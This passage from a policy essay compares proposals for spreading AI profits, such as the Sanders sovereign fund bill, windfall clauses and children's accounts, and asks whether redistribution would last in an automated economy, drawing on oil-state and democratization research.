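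Vance's reasoning is close to Meade's, but he didn't explain who would own the shares or how they would vote. Republicans also disagree about the idea. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, opposes government stakes, Jason Ma (2026) reported for Fortune.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, puts less weight on ownership. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he starts with measures that help people keep their jobs or compensate them for lower pay. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, he would add long-term income support, perhaps funded by taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains. He mentions universal capital accounts in a single sentence, as another option.

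| Proposal | Who gives up money or shares | Who owns the shares | Who votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill | Shareholders of large AI companies | A federal fund | A seven-member commission |
| Donated stakes, as OpenAI has discussed | AI companies that volunteer | A public fund | Undecided |
| Trump administration's "pre-distribution" | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided, but Vance wants the public to have a say |
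| Amodei's capital accounts | Undecided | Presumably individuals | Undecided |

None of these plans is close to paying anyone. Roll Call judged in June that the Sanders bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and it will lapse if it hasn't passed when this Congress ends in January 2027. NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants* reported that officials hadn't worked out a legal way for companies to hand over shares. Trump ordered preparations for a sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, but he can't create one without Congress, as the Cato Institute's Tad DeHaven points out. Cameron's *Silicon Valley Socialism* (October 2026) still described the AI wealth fund as an idea in circulation.

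### Paying for the shares

The government could also buy shares in AI companies, or accept them in return for subsidies, as it did in 2025 when it took about 10% of the chip maker Intel. According to the American Action Forum, the Trump administration has taken stakes in more than a dozen companies. AI companies need a lot of money, and The Financial Express suggests the government could supply some of it in exchange for shares.

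Buying shares at the market price redistributes much less than receiving them free, because the price already reflects the profits investors expect. If the government borrows at 4.5% to buy AI shares that return 8% on average, it gains an average of $3.50 a year for every $100 of shares, as a reward for taking the risk. To pay each American $1,020 a year from that gain, it would have to borrow about $10 trillion.

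Purchases, which Trammell recommends, make more sense for a country with no AI companies to tax. They protect the country if AI turns out to be worth much more than investors expect, but it needs savings to make them.

### Lessons from Alaska and Norway

Sanders cites Alaska and Norway as proof that public funds work. Both invested income from oil, and both have lasted for decades.

| | Value of the fund | Value per resident |
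|---|---|---|
| Norway | About $2 trillion | About $360,000 |
| Alaska | $89 billion | About $120,000 |
| Sanders's proposed fund | $7 trillion | About $20,500 |

A US national fund would need about $122 trillion, more than the world produces in a year, to hold as much per person as Norway's does.

Alaska is the better guide to what Americans might receive. It has paid its residents a dividend for decades, and the findings in the Sanders bill list payments of $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. The dividend fell by more than two-thirds over those years without a similar fall in the fund's value, because state legislators decide how much goes to residents and how much to public services. In 2022 they also added a payment to help with energy bills.

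Alaska draws about 5% of its fund each year, the same share as in the Sanders bill. That is roughly $6,000 per resident, but the 2025 dividend was only a sixth of it. If Congress paid out the same share of the draw, each American's cheque would be about $170 instead of $1,020. People would still benefit from the rest through better services or lower taxes, but they might not think of it as income from something they own.

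Norway's fund helps to pay for the government's budget rather than sending cheques to citizens. The budget may draw about 3% of the fund's value in an average year. The fund invests only abroad and spreads its money over thousands of companies, so no single failure matters much. It typically owns between 1% and 2% of each company, and therefore rarely decides how one is run. Its largest holdings include Nvidia and Microsoft, so Norwegians already have a public stake in AI.

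The Hoover Institution says Norway's fund is widely regarded as the best governed in the world, but Norwegian politicians still argue about which companies it should exclude and how it should vote. Politicians would have much more to dispute if a fund held half of the votes in every large American AI company.

The comparison with oil also fails in a more basic way. DeHaven points out, in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*, that Norway and Alaska invested revenue from resources their governments already owned or controlled. AI companies belong to their shareholders. A tax also doesn't change how much oil is in the ground, but it could discourage companies from paying to train new AI models.

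Sanders replies that AI is a public resource too, since developers trained their models on centuries of books, songs, code and conversation without paying most of the authors. This is a serious argument for giving the public part of the profits from AI models. It works less well for chip makers and robot factories, which the bill would tax at the same rate. It also doesn't justify giving the money only to Americans, since people all over the world wrote the training data.

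### Objections to a state that owns AI companies

The US Constitution requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. The Sanders bill calls its levy an excise tax on AI business, and governments don't compensate people for taxes. Opponents could argue that a demand for half of a company's shares, with voting rights, is in fact a taking. Letting companies pay the same value in cash would make the levy look more like an ordinary tax, but the public would not get the votes Sanders wants.

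A government that owns an AI company also has to regulate it. DeHaven adds that the government buys from these companies, investigates them and may prosecute them. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) accepts the aim of sharing the wealth but warns that public ownership would entangle the public interest with corporate profits. For example, a safety regulator might want to delay a new model. If the delay would cut the value of AI companies by 10%, each American would stand to lose about $100 a year under the Sanders bill, and politicians would soon hear complaints.

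The same pressure could lead to bailouts. The bill forbids the fund from rescuing AI companies, but Congress could still rescue them with other money. If tens of millions of families relied on the payments, Congress would find it hard to ignore a crash in AI shares.

Competition might suffer as well. If OpenAI cuts its prices and takes $1 billion of profit from Anthropic, a fund that owns half of both gains nothing, and it loses money if Anthropic then cuts its prices too. As an investor, the fund would be better off if the two never competed. The bill bans the commission from coordinating rival companies, but the American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce the ban when the fund's directors have the same goals at every company.

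Supporters reply that careful design can prevent most of these conflicts. Winston Ma (2026), in *AI needs its own sovereign fund*, uses the examples of funds in Singapore and South Korea to argue that governments can separate ownership from regulation. The Sanders bill has some safeguards of this kind. Commissioners couldn't own shares in AI companies or work for one for five years after leaving the job, and they would have to publish their votes. Non-voting shares would go further and be closer to Meade's plan.

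But Sanders wants the fund to have votes, which creates a conflict that better rules can't remove. The fund has to earn money for Americans and also stop companies from doing profitable things that eliminate Americans' jobs. If it used its votes to slow automation and AI shares fell by 30%, the yearly payment would drop from $1,020 to about $715. Some people would accept that trade, but a public that wants both money and control can't judge the commission on only one of them.

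A fund that holds only AI companies is also a risky bet on who will profit from AI. The Sanders fund would gain only if suppliers kept the savings from automation, not if customers or the owners of sites with power did. A fund that also held land, power companies and the firms that use robots would protect people in more of these cases. OpenAI's proposal to invest in the broader economy is better in this respect, though the fund would be small if it relied on donations.

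### Windfall clauses

Under a windfall clause, an AI company promises to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the idea in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). Because such profits are unlikely, the promise has a low expected cost when the company makes it, so the company may agree to terms that it would fight later.

Suppose a company promises to give away 20% of any profit above 1% of world output (about $1 trillion a year). Even Nvidia would owe nothing yet. A company with profits of $2 trillion would owe $200 billion, or about $25 for each person on Earth. But ten companies with profits of $900 billion each would owe nothing, despite earning $9 trillion between them. The promise works best if one company earns almost all the profits, but that company would also be the hardest to force to pay.

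A company can renegotiate a promise to share future profits as those profits come closer, as OpenAI did. In 2019, it capped the profits of its first investors at 100 times their investment and promised the rest to its non-profit parent. It removed the cap in 2025, long before anyone had reached it, and gave the non-profit a stake of about 26% instead. That stake is still very valuable, but a binding contract with outsiders who could sue would be harder to change than OpenAI's original promise was.

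### Employee ownership

Companies could carry out Freeman's proposal for worker ownership by giving shares to staff directly or through a trust. In an American employee stock ownership plan, the trust can borrow money to buy the shares, and the company repays the loan from its profits. Most employees have little to invest, and this lets them become owners without saving first.

Giving workers shares in their employer would help a driver whose firm buys robots, provided the driver keeps the shares after losing the job. Workers who own part of a firm may also accept useful machines more readily, since they receive some of the savings.

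Employee ownership is much less useful for spreading gains across a whole country, because profits per worker vary widely. Suppose a chip maker and a home care company each have 40,000 employees and give them a tenth of the profits. The chip maker earns $300 billion a year, so each employee receives $750,000. The care company earns $100 million, so each receives $250. People who are unemployed or work for the government get nothing. As machines replace more workers, fewer people would share in the profits of each firm.

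Employees who own shares in their company also risk losing their jobs and savings together if it fails. Shares make up for much lost pay only where owners earn rents, so Freeman's plan suits firms that earn rents and still employ many people. It can't replace a broader fund if most people have no employer.

### Accounts for children and access to private companies

Individual accounts avoid creating a powerful public shareholder. The United States already has a small version, set up by a 2025 tax law that gives $1,000 to each American child born from 2025 to 2028. The money goes into a "Trump account" that invests in funds of American shares. Families can add up to $5,000 a year, and the child generally can't withdraw the money before turning 18.

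| Account at age 18 | 8% return | 20% return |
|---|---|---|
| Government's $1,000 only | $4,000 | $26,600 |
| With $5,000 a year from the family | $191,000 | $667,000 |

At an 8% annual return, the child of rich parents ends up with almost 48 times as much as the child whose parents can't contribute. The accounts spread ownership to everyone, but they could also widen the gap. A government could reduce the gap by giving poor children more and limiting what rich families add. Giving every newborn in the United States $20,500, the amount per person in Sanders's fund, would cost roughly $74 billion a year, based on about 3.6 million births. At 8%, each child's $20,500 would grow to about $82,000 by age 18.

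Children's accounts don't help workers who lose their jobs in the next 18 years. They can also go unclaimed. Britain opened similar accounts for children born between 2002 and 2011, and hundreds of thousands of them still had not claimed their money years after turning 18.

Small savers would also benefit from access to private companies, which account for a growing part of corporate capital. American rules generally limit private share offerings to people with a net worth of at least $1 million, excluding their home, or an income above $200,000. Governments could relax those limits or let ordinary pension funds invest more in private companies. But private companies disclose less, the funds that hold them charge higher fees, and the public may get the investments that experts have already refused.

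Letting more people buy shares wouldn't redistribute much by itself, because they would pay a price that already includes years of hoped-for profits. Extending ownership to people with no savings requires a gift from taxpayers, existing shareholders or the company.

People who own shares individually can also sell them. Russia gave its citizens vouchers for state companies in 1992, and many people who needed cash sold theirs cheaply to investors building large stakes. In an economy without wages, anyone who sold their shares to pay a medical bill might never be able to buy them back. A government could prevent this by letting people spend the dividends but not sell the shares, though they would have less freedom than other owners. A public fund also keeps people from selling too soon, but it leaves them dependent on politicians to continue the payments.

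## Would redistribution last if most people's work were no longer needed?

Taxes and public funds spread the gains only while governments maintain them. Today, governments need workers to pay taxes, run the economy and serve in the army, so workers can put pressure on them. If governments no longer needed workers for these things, redistribution would depend much more on laws that its opponents might be able to change. Evidence from oil states suggests that established democracies could keep sharing the gains, while dictators would find it easier to stay in power.

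### How workers won political power

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that European elites gave ordinary people the vote mainly to prevent revolution. Elites could have handed out money instead, but they could have stopped paying once the unrest was over. The vote let people set taxes themselves.

Suppose an elite pays each poor person $10,000 in any year when revolution threatens and nothing in other years. If people value next year's dollar at 95 cents, then during a year of unrest:

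value of the elite's promise = $10,000 × (1 + 19 × chance of a threat in each later year)

If revolution threatens in one year out of ten, the elite's promise to pay people $10,000 in each year of threat is worth $29,000 to them. A democracy that paid $10,000 every year would be worth $200,000. People who expect to gain $100,000 from a revolution would therefore accept the vote but reject the promise. If revolution threatened in nine years out of ten, the promise would be worth $181,000, and the elite could keep power by paying. Acemoglu and Robinson use this argument to explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest left-wing party, built a welfare state without becoming a democracy, while Britain and France extended the vote.

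Some politicians gave this as their motive. Introducing electoral reform in 1831, the British prime minister, Earl Grey, said its principle was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and taxes rose from 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927, although the First World War also pushed them up. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* notes that the revolutions of 1848 in France and parts of Germany preceded reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands.

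Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, rivalry within the elite and pressure from the middle class probably also helped extend the vote, especially to women. The more these other causes mattered, the less democracy depends on workers' economic importance.

Trammell and Patel discuss a 2021 argument by Ben Garfinkel that automation could reverse this process. Strikes and refusals to fight would achieve nothing if machines did the work and the fighting. Industrial elites also gained from educating their workforce, and that benefit would disappear. Garfinkel adds that democracy has been common for only about two of the fifty centuries since the first states appeared. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel similarly argues that modern democracies depend on unusual conditions that may not last.

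In the example, an elite that could defeat any revolution would not need to pay people or give them the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *A Theory of Political Transitions*, show that an elite will pay for an army to prevent democracy if the army costs less than the taxes that voters would impose. Suppose democracy would cost each rich family $100,000 a year in taxes, and soldiers to prevent it would cost $150,000. The family would be better off accepting democracy, but if robots could do the soldiers' job for $20,000, it would be better off with repression.

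### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, apply this reasoning to companies as well as governments. They argue that powerful organisations look after people because people produce taxes or profits and can threaten an organisation's hold on power. Their "intelligence curse" is the loss of these incentives once AI can replace people.

A government might spend $150,000 on a child's education and later collect $400,000 in tax from the adult. If machines do the adult's job, the government still pays for the education but gets no tax in return. Drago and Laine apply the same point to teachers, arguing that parents' preference for human teachers doesn't make those jobs safe, because someone still has to pay for the schools.

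*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) adds that governments rely on people to staff their security forces and legal systems. Soldiers and officials can refuse an order, which limits what a ruler can do, and machines that always obeyed would remove that limit.

Governments also support people who don't bring in money. Democracies spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom will never work again. Pensioners vote, and younger people support them partly because they expect to grow old themselves. So losing economic value doesn't by itself end government support. That support is more likely to end if people also lose the ability to remove their government.

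### What happened in oil states

A rentier state gets much of its income from a resource such as oil instead of from taxing its people's work. If the intelligence curse is real, these states should already show something like it.

Ross (2015) reviewed the research on resource wealth and politics and found robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. But Haber and Menaldo (2009), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over long periods and found that growing dependence on resources didn't undermine democracy.

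In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) re-examined Haber and Menaldo's later dataset, which goes back to 1800, and found that the link between oil and democratization depends on the period. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democracies about as often as other countries. After 1980, countries without much oil became democracies at more than twice the rate of producers and five times the rate of the larger producers.

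Andersen and Ross attribute the change to the 1970s, when governments seized foreign oil companies' assets or renegotiated their contracts. Before then, the companies kept most of the profit. Oil seems to have protected dictators only once their governments controlled the money.

This explanation suggests a risk in public ownership of AI, which would give governments income that doesn't depend on their citizens' work. The risk depends on the amount, and the $350 billion a year that Sanders's fund could pay out equals only about 4% of what American governments collect in taxes. If AI profits stayed in private hands, the oil comparison would be weaker, and the main risk would be that a few owners gained control of the government.

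Two other studies make it less likely that the link between oil and dictatorship is a coincidence. *The Long-Run Effects of Oil Wealth on Development* (Cassidy, 2019) compares countries by the geological basins where oil can form, which no government can influence. It finds that oil made countries richer but less democratic and more corrupt. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* looks at 36 countries whose production had peaked and finds that governments became more accountable as output declined.

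Oil tends to do less harm to democracy in countries that are already democratic. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* compares 12 oil countries with combinations of similar countries that had no oil shock. In the long run, oil reduced democracy in most of the 12, but not in those that had been highly democratic beforehand. In *Ballots over Barrels*, Swenson and Schmoll find that a huge oil discovery in Guyana has not transformed its politics in the way the resource curse predicts, although Guyana has had little time to change.

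Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, long before it found oil. It already had capable officials, working courts, little corruption and a critical press. Drago and Laine therefore doubt that many countries could copy it. Norway also relies less on oil revenue than most rentier states do. By Drago and Laine's figures, oil provides about 30% of its government's revenue, compared with 75% in Saudi Arabia, so the government still gets most of its money from taxpayers. A fully automated democracy might have Norway's institutions but not its dependence on workers, and no oil state has had that combination.

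Dictators differ in how they treat their people. Drago and Laine cite Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from resources between 1995 and 2014.

| Deaths of young children per 1,000 births | 1971 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Oman | 159 | 9 |
| Equatorial Guinea | 263 | 109 |

Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers in Oman and most other Gulf monarchies built welfare states because they feared revolt. *Position* (2026), which defends token taxes, is therefore wrong to cite Oman as a rentier state where most people live in abject poverty. But Oman isn't very reassuring, because its rulers were generous when they felt threatened, and Drago and Laine expect AI to make revolts easier to detect and defeat.

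Drago and Laine also think AI could have a stronger effect than oil. Oil states still need people to run wells and guard palaces, and rulers who expect the oil to run out have a reason to develop other industries. A fully automated economy might be rich enough for its owners to support everyone at little cost, but they argue that people without power couldn't count on such generosity, because competition and greed have no natural stopping point.

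### Could people keep their influence?

Trammell and Patel argue that redistribution should become easier as long as democracy lasts. High taxes on workers can discourage work, but that problem disappears when nobody needs to work. Taxes on capital could still slow growth or drive investment abroad.

Democracy could also become less stable if redistribution did less economic damage. In *A Theory of Political Transitions*, voters respond by choosing higher taxes, which gives the rich more reason to support a coup. Suppose a coup would cost owners 60% of a year's income and free them from redistributive taxes for five years. At a tax rate of 10%, they would save only 50%, so the coup wouldn't be worthwhile. At 40%, they would save 200%. Acemoglu and Robinson apply this argument to economies that depend on natural resources, and it fits an automated economy just as well.

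Public opinion might help redistribution last. Trammell and Patel note that people tend to see income from capital, especially inherited capital, as less deserved than wages. Voters might therefore accept very high taxes on it without wanting the state to interfere with other personal rights. This fits Weinzierl's point that such taxes could make the system seem more legitimate.

This would help less at first, because many of the largest AI fortunes would belong to founders whom the public may think earned them. Recipients could also seem undeserving. Many people support pensions because pensioners paid in during their working lives, but someone who had never had a job wouldn't have paid in. If owners expect voters to regard their wealth as undeserved, they have more reason to keep voters from power.

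Trammell and Patel also argue that people who aren't needed for production can still have power if they can cause enough damage. For instance, AI might help more people make biological weapons. Trammell and Patel compare losing the political power that came with work to losing the fitness that came with physical labour. People who no longer do physical work can go to the gym, and a society could likewise find other ways to keep power widely shared.

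But a strike can hurt an employer for a week and then end, while a virus could kill the people it was meant to protect. Threats to release one would reward whoever was most willing to carry them out, and would give governments a strong case for mass surveillance. Trammell and Patel themselves warn that a robotic army could let a government without popular support suppress a revolution. Boix, in *AI and democracy*, finds that AI seems to help states monitor and repress people.

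Preserving people's power to disrupt also conflicts with safety. Drago and Laine want to protect the world against AI-enabled disasters, partly because fear of them encourages governments to centralise control, but success would reduce everyone's power to disrupt. They would instead preserve people's influence by developing AI that makes workers more productive and by giving individuals control over their own AI systems. Trammell and Patel consider it hopeless to keep human labour essential for ever, though such tools could give democracies more time to prepare.

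### Which arrangements would be hardest to cancel?

| Arrangement | How a later government could end it | How owners could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Cash benefits | Pass an ordinary budget | Lobby for cuts |
| Voting shares in a public fund | Change the law or divert the payouts | Move new business into another company |
| Voting shares held by individuals | Confiscate them or tax the dividends heavily | Buy them cheaply from people who need money |
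| Constitutional right to an income | Amend the constitution or defy the courts | Campaign for an amendment or friendlier judges |

Cash benefits are the easiest to cut, and a government may not need a vote to do it if inflation reduces their value. A payment fixed at $1,020 a year would lose about a quarter of its value in ten years if prices rose by 3% a year. The main protection is that millions of recipients would notice an open cut and could vote against it.

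Taking back shares is more visible than cutting benefits, and courts generally protect property better than benefits. Voting shares also let the public oppose some attempts to weaken its stake. But if the public owns 50 of a company's 100 shares and the company issues 25 more to its founders, the public's share of the votes falls from 50% to 40%. Individual shareholders would find it harder than a single fund to organise against this, though a hostile government could take over a fund more easily than millions of separate accounts.

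Land reforms show that governments can reverse even a transfer of property. In Chile, after the 1973 coup, 43% of the land that Salvador Allende's government had expropriated was returned to its former owners or otherwise excluded from the reform. Venezuela's military government immediately repealed a 1948 land reform. Reforms lasted longer in South Korea and Taiwan, where elites themselves redistributed land because they feared communist unrest. Acemoglu and Robinson add that the period between passing a reform and carrying it out is especially dangerous, since opponents can still prevent their losses. A government that wanted to distribute AI shares would therefore be safer doing it quickly.

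Constitutional rules are harder to change than ordinary laws. An amendment to the US Constitution normally needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, so 13 states can block one. But these rules can still change, as they did in 1913, when an amendment removed constitutional limits that had prevented the United States from using an income tax.

A constitution could also protect owners from very high taxes, which might make them less likely to resist redistribution. In the coup example, owners would gain nothing from a coup if the constitution credibly limited the tax to 10%. But the limit would restrict how much everyone else could receive, and it would work only if owners expected later voters to respect it.

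The vote protects all these arrangements, but people can lose the vote too. France introduced universal male suffrage in 1848, took the vote away from 2.8 million men in 1850 and had a coup in 1851. Argentina moved in and out of democracy several times between 1912 and 1983.

*Position* recommends passing token taxes before governments lose their incentive to care about citizens. Acting early makes sense while workers still have leverage, but a later government could repeal a tax as easily as it could cut a benefit. Workers would do better to use that leverage to win shares or constitutional rights, which are harder to take away. They would also need lasting limits on who can command robotic police and armies, because a ruler whose forces never refuse an order could ignore shareholders and courts.
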